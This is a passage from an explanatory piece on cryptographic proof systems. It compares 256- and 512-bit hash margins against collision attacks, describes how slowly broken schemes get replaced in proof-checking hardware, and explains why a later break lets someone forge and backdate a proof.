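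Larger margins protect against attacks like the one on HAWK. Finding a collision between 256-bit fingerprints by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. An attack that halved this exponent would need only about 2⁶⁴ steps, which a large computing centre can manage. With 512-bit fingerprints, the same attack would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps. In a hash tree with a billion blocks, the longer fingerprints add only about a kilobyte for each block the prover reveals. No feasible margin would help against a practical polynomial-time attack.

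An overseer must also be able to replace a broken scheme quickly. AI Frontiers reports a NIST estimate that new cryptographic algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use. Hardware that refuses to run software without a valid proof would be especially slow to change if the proof-checking method were built into the chip.

A future break threatens proofs less than encryption. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them after the break, but a prover has to cheat before the verifier decides. If the verifier chose a fresh hash function for an interactive argument in 2026, a method for finding collisions discovered in 2030 would not cast doubt on the result. But if a proof is a single document, someone could forge it after the break and backdate it. To keep relying on such proofs, the overseer needs a trustworthy record of when it received each one, and that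 record can't depend on the broken scheme.
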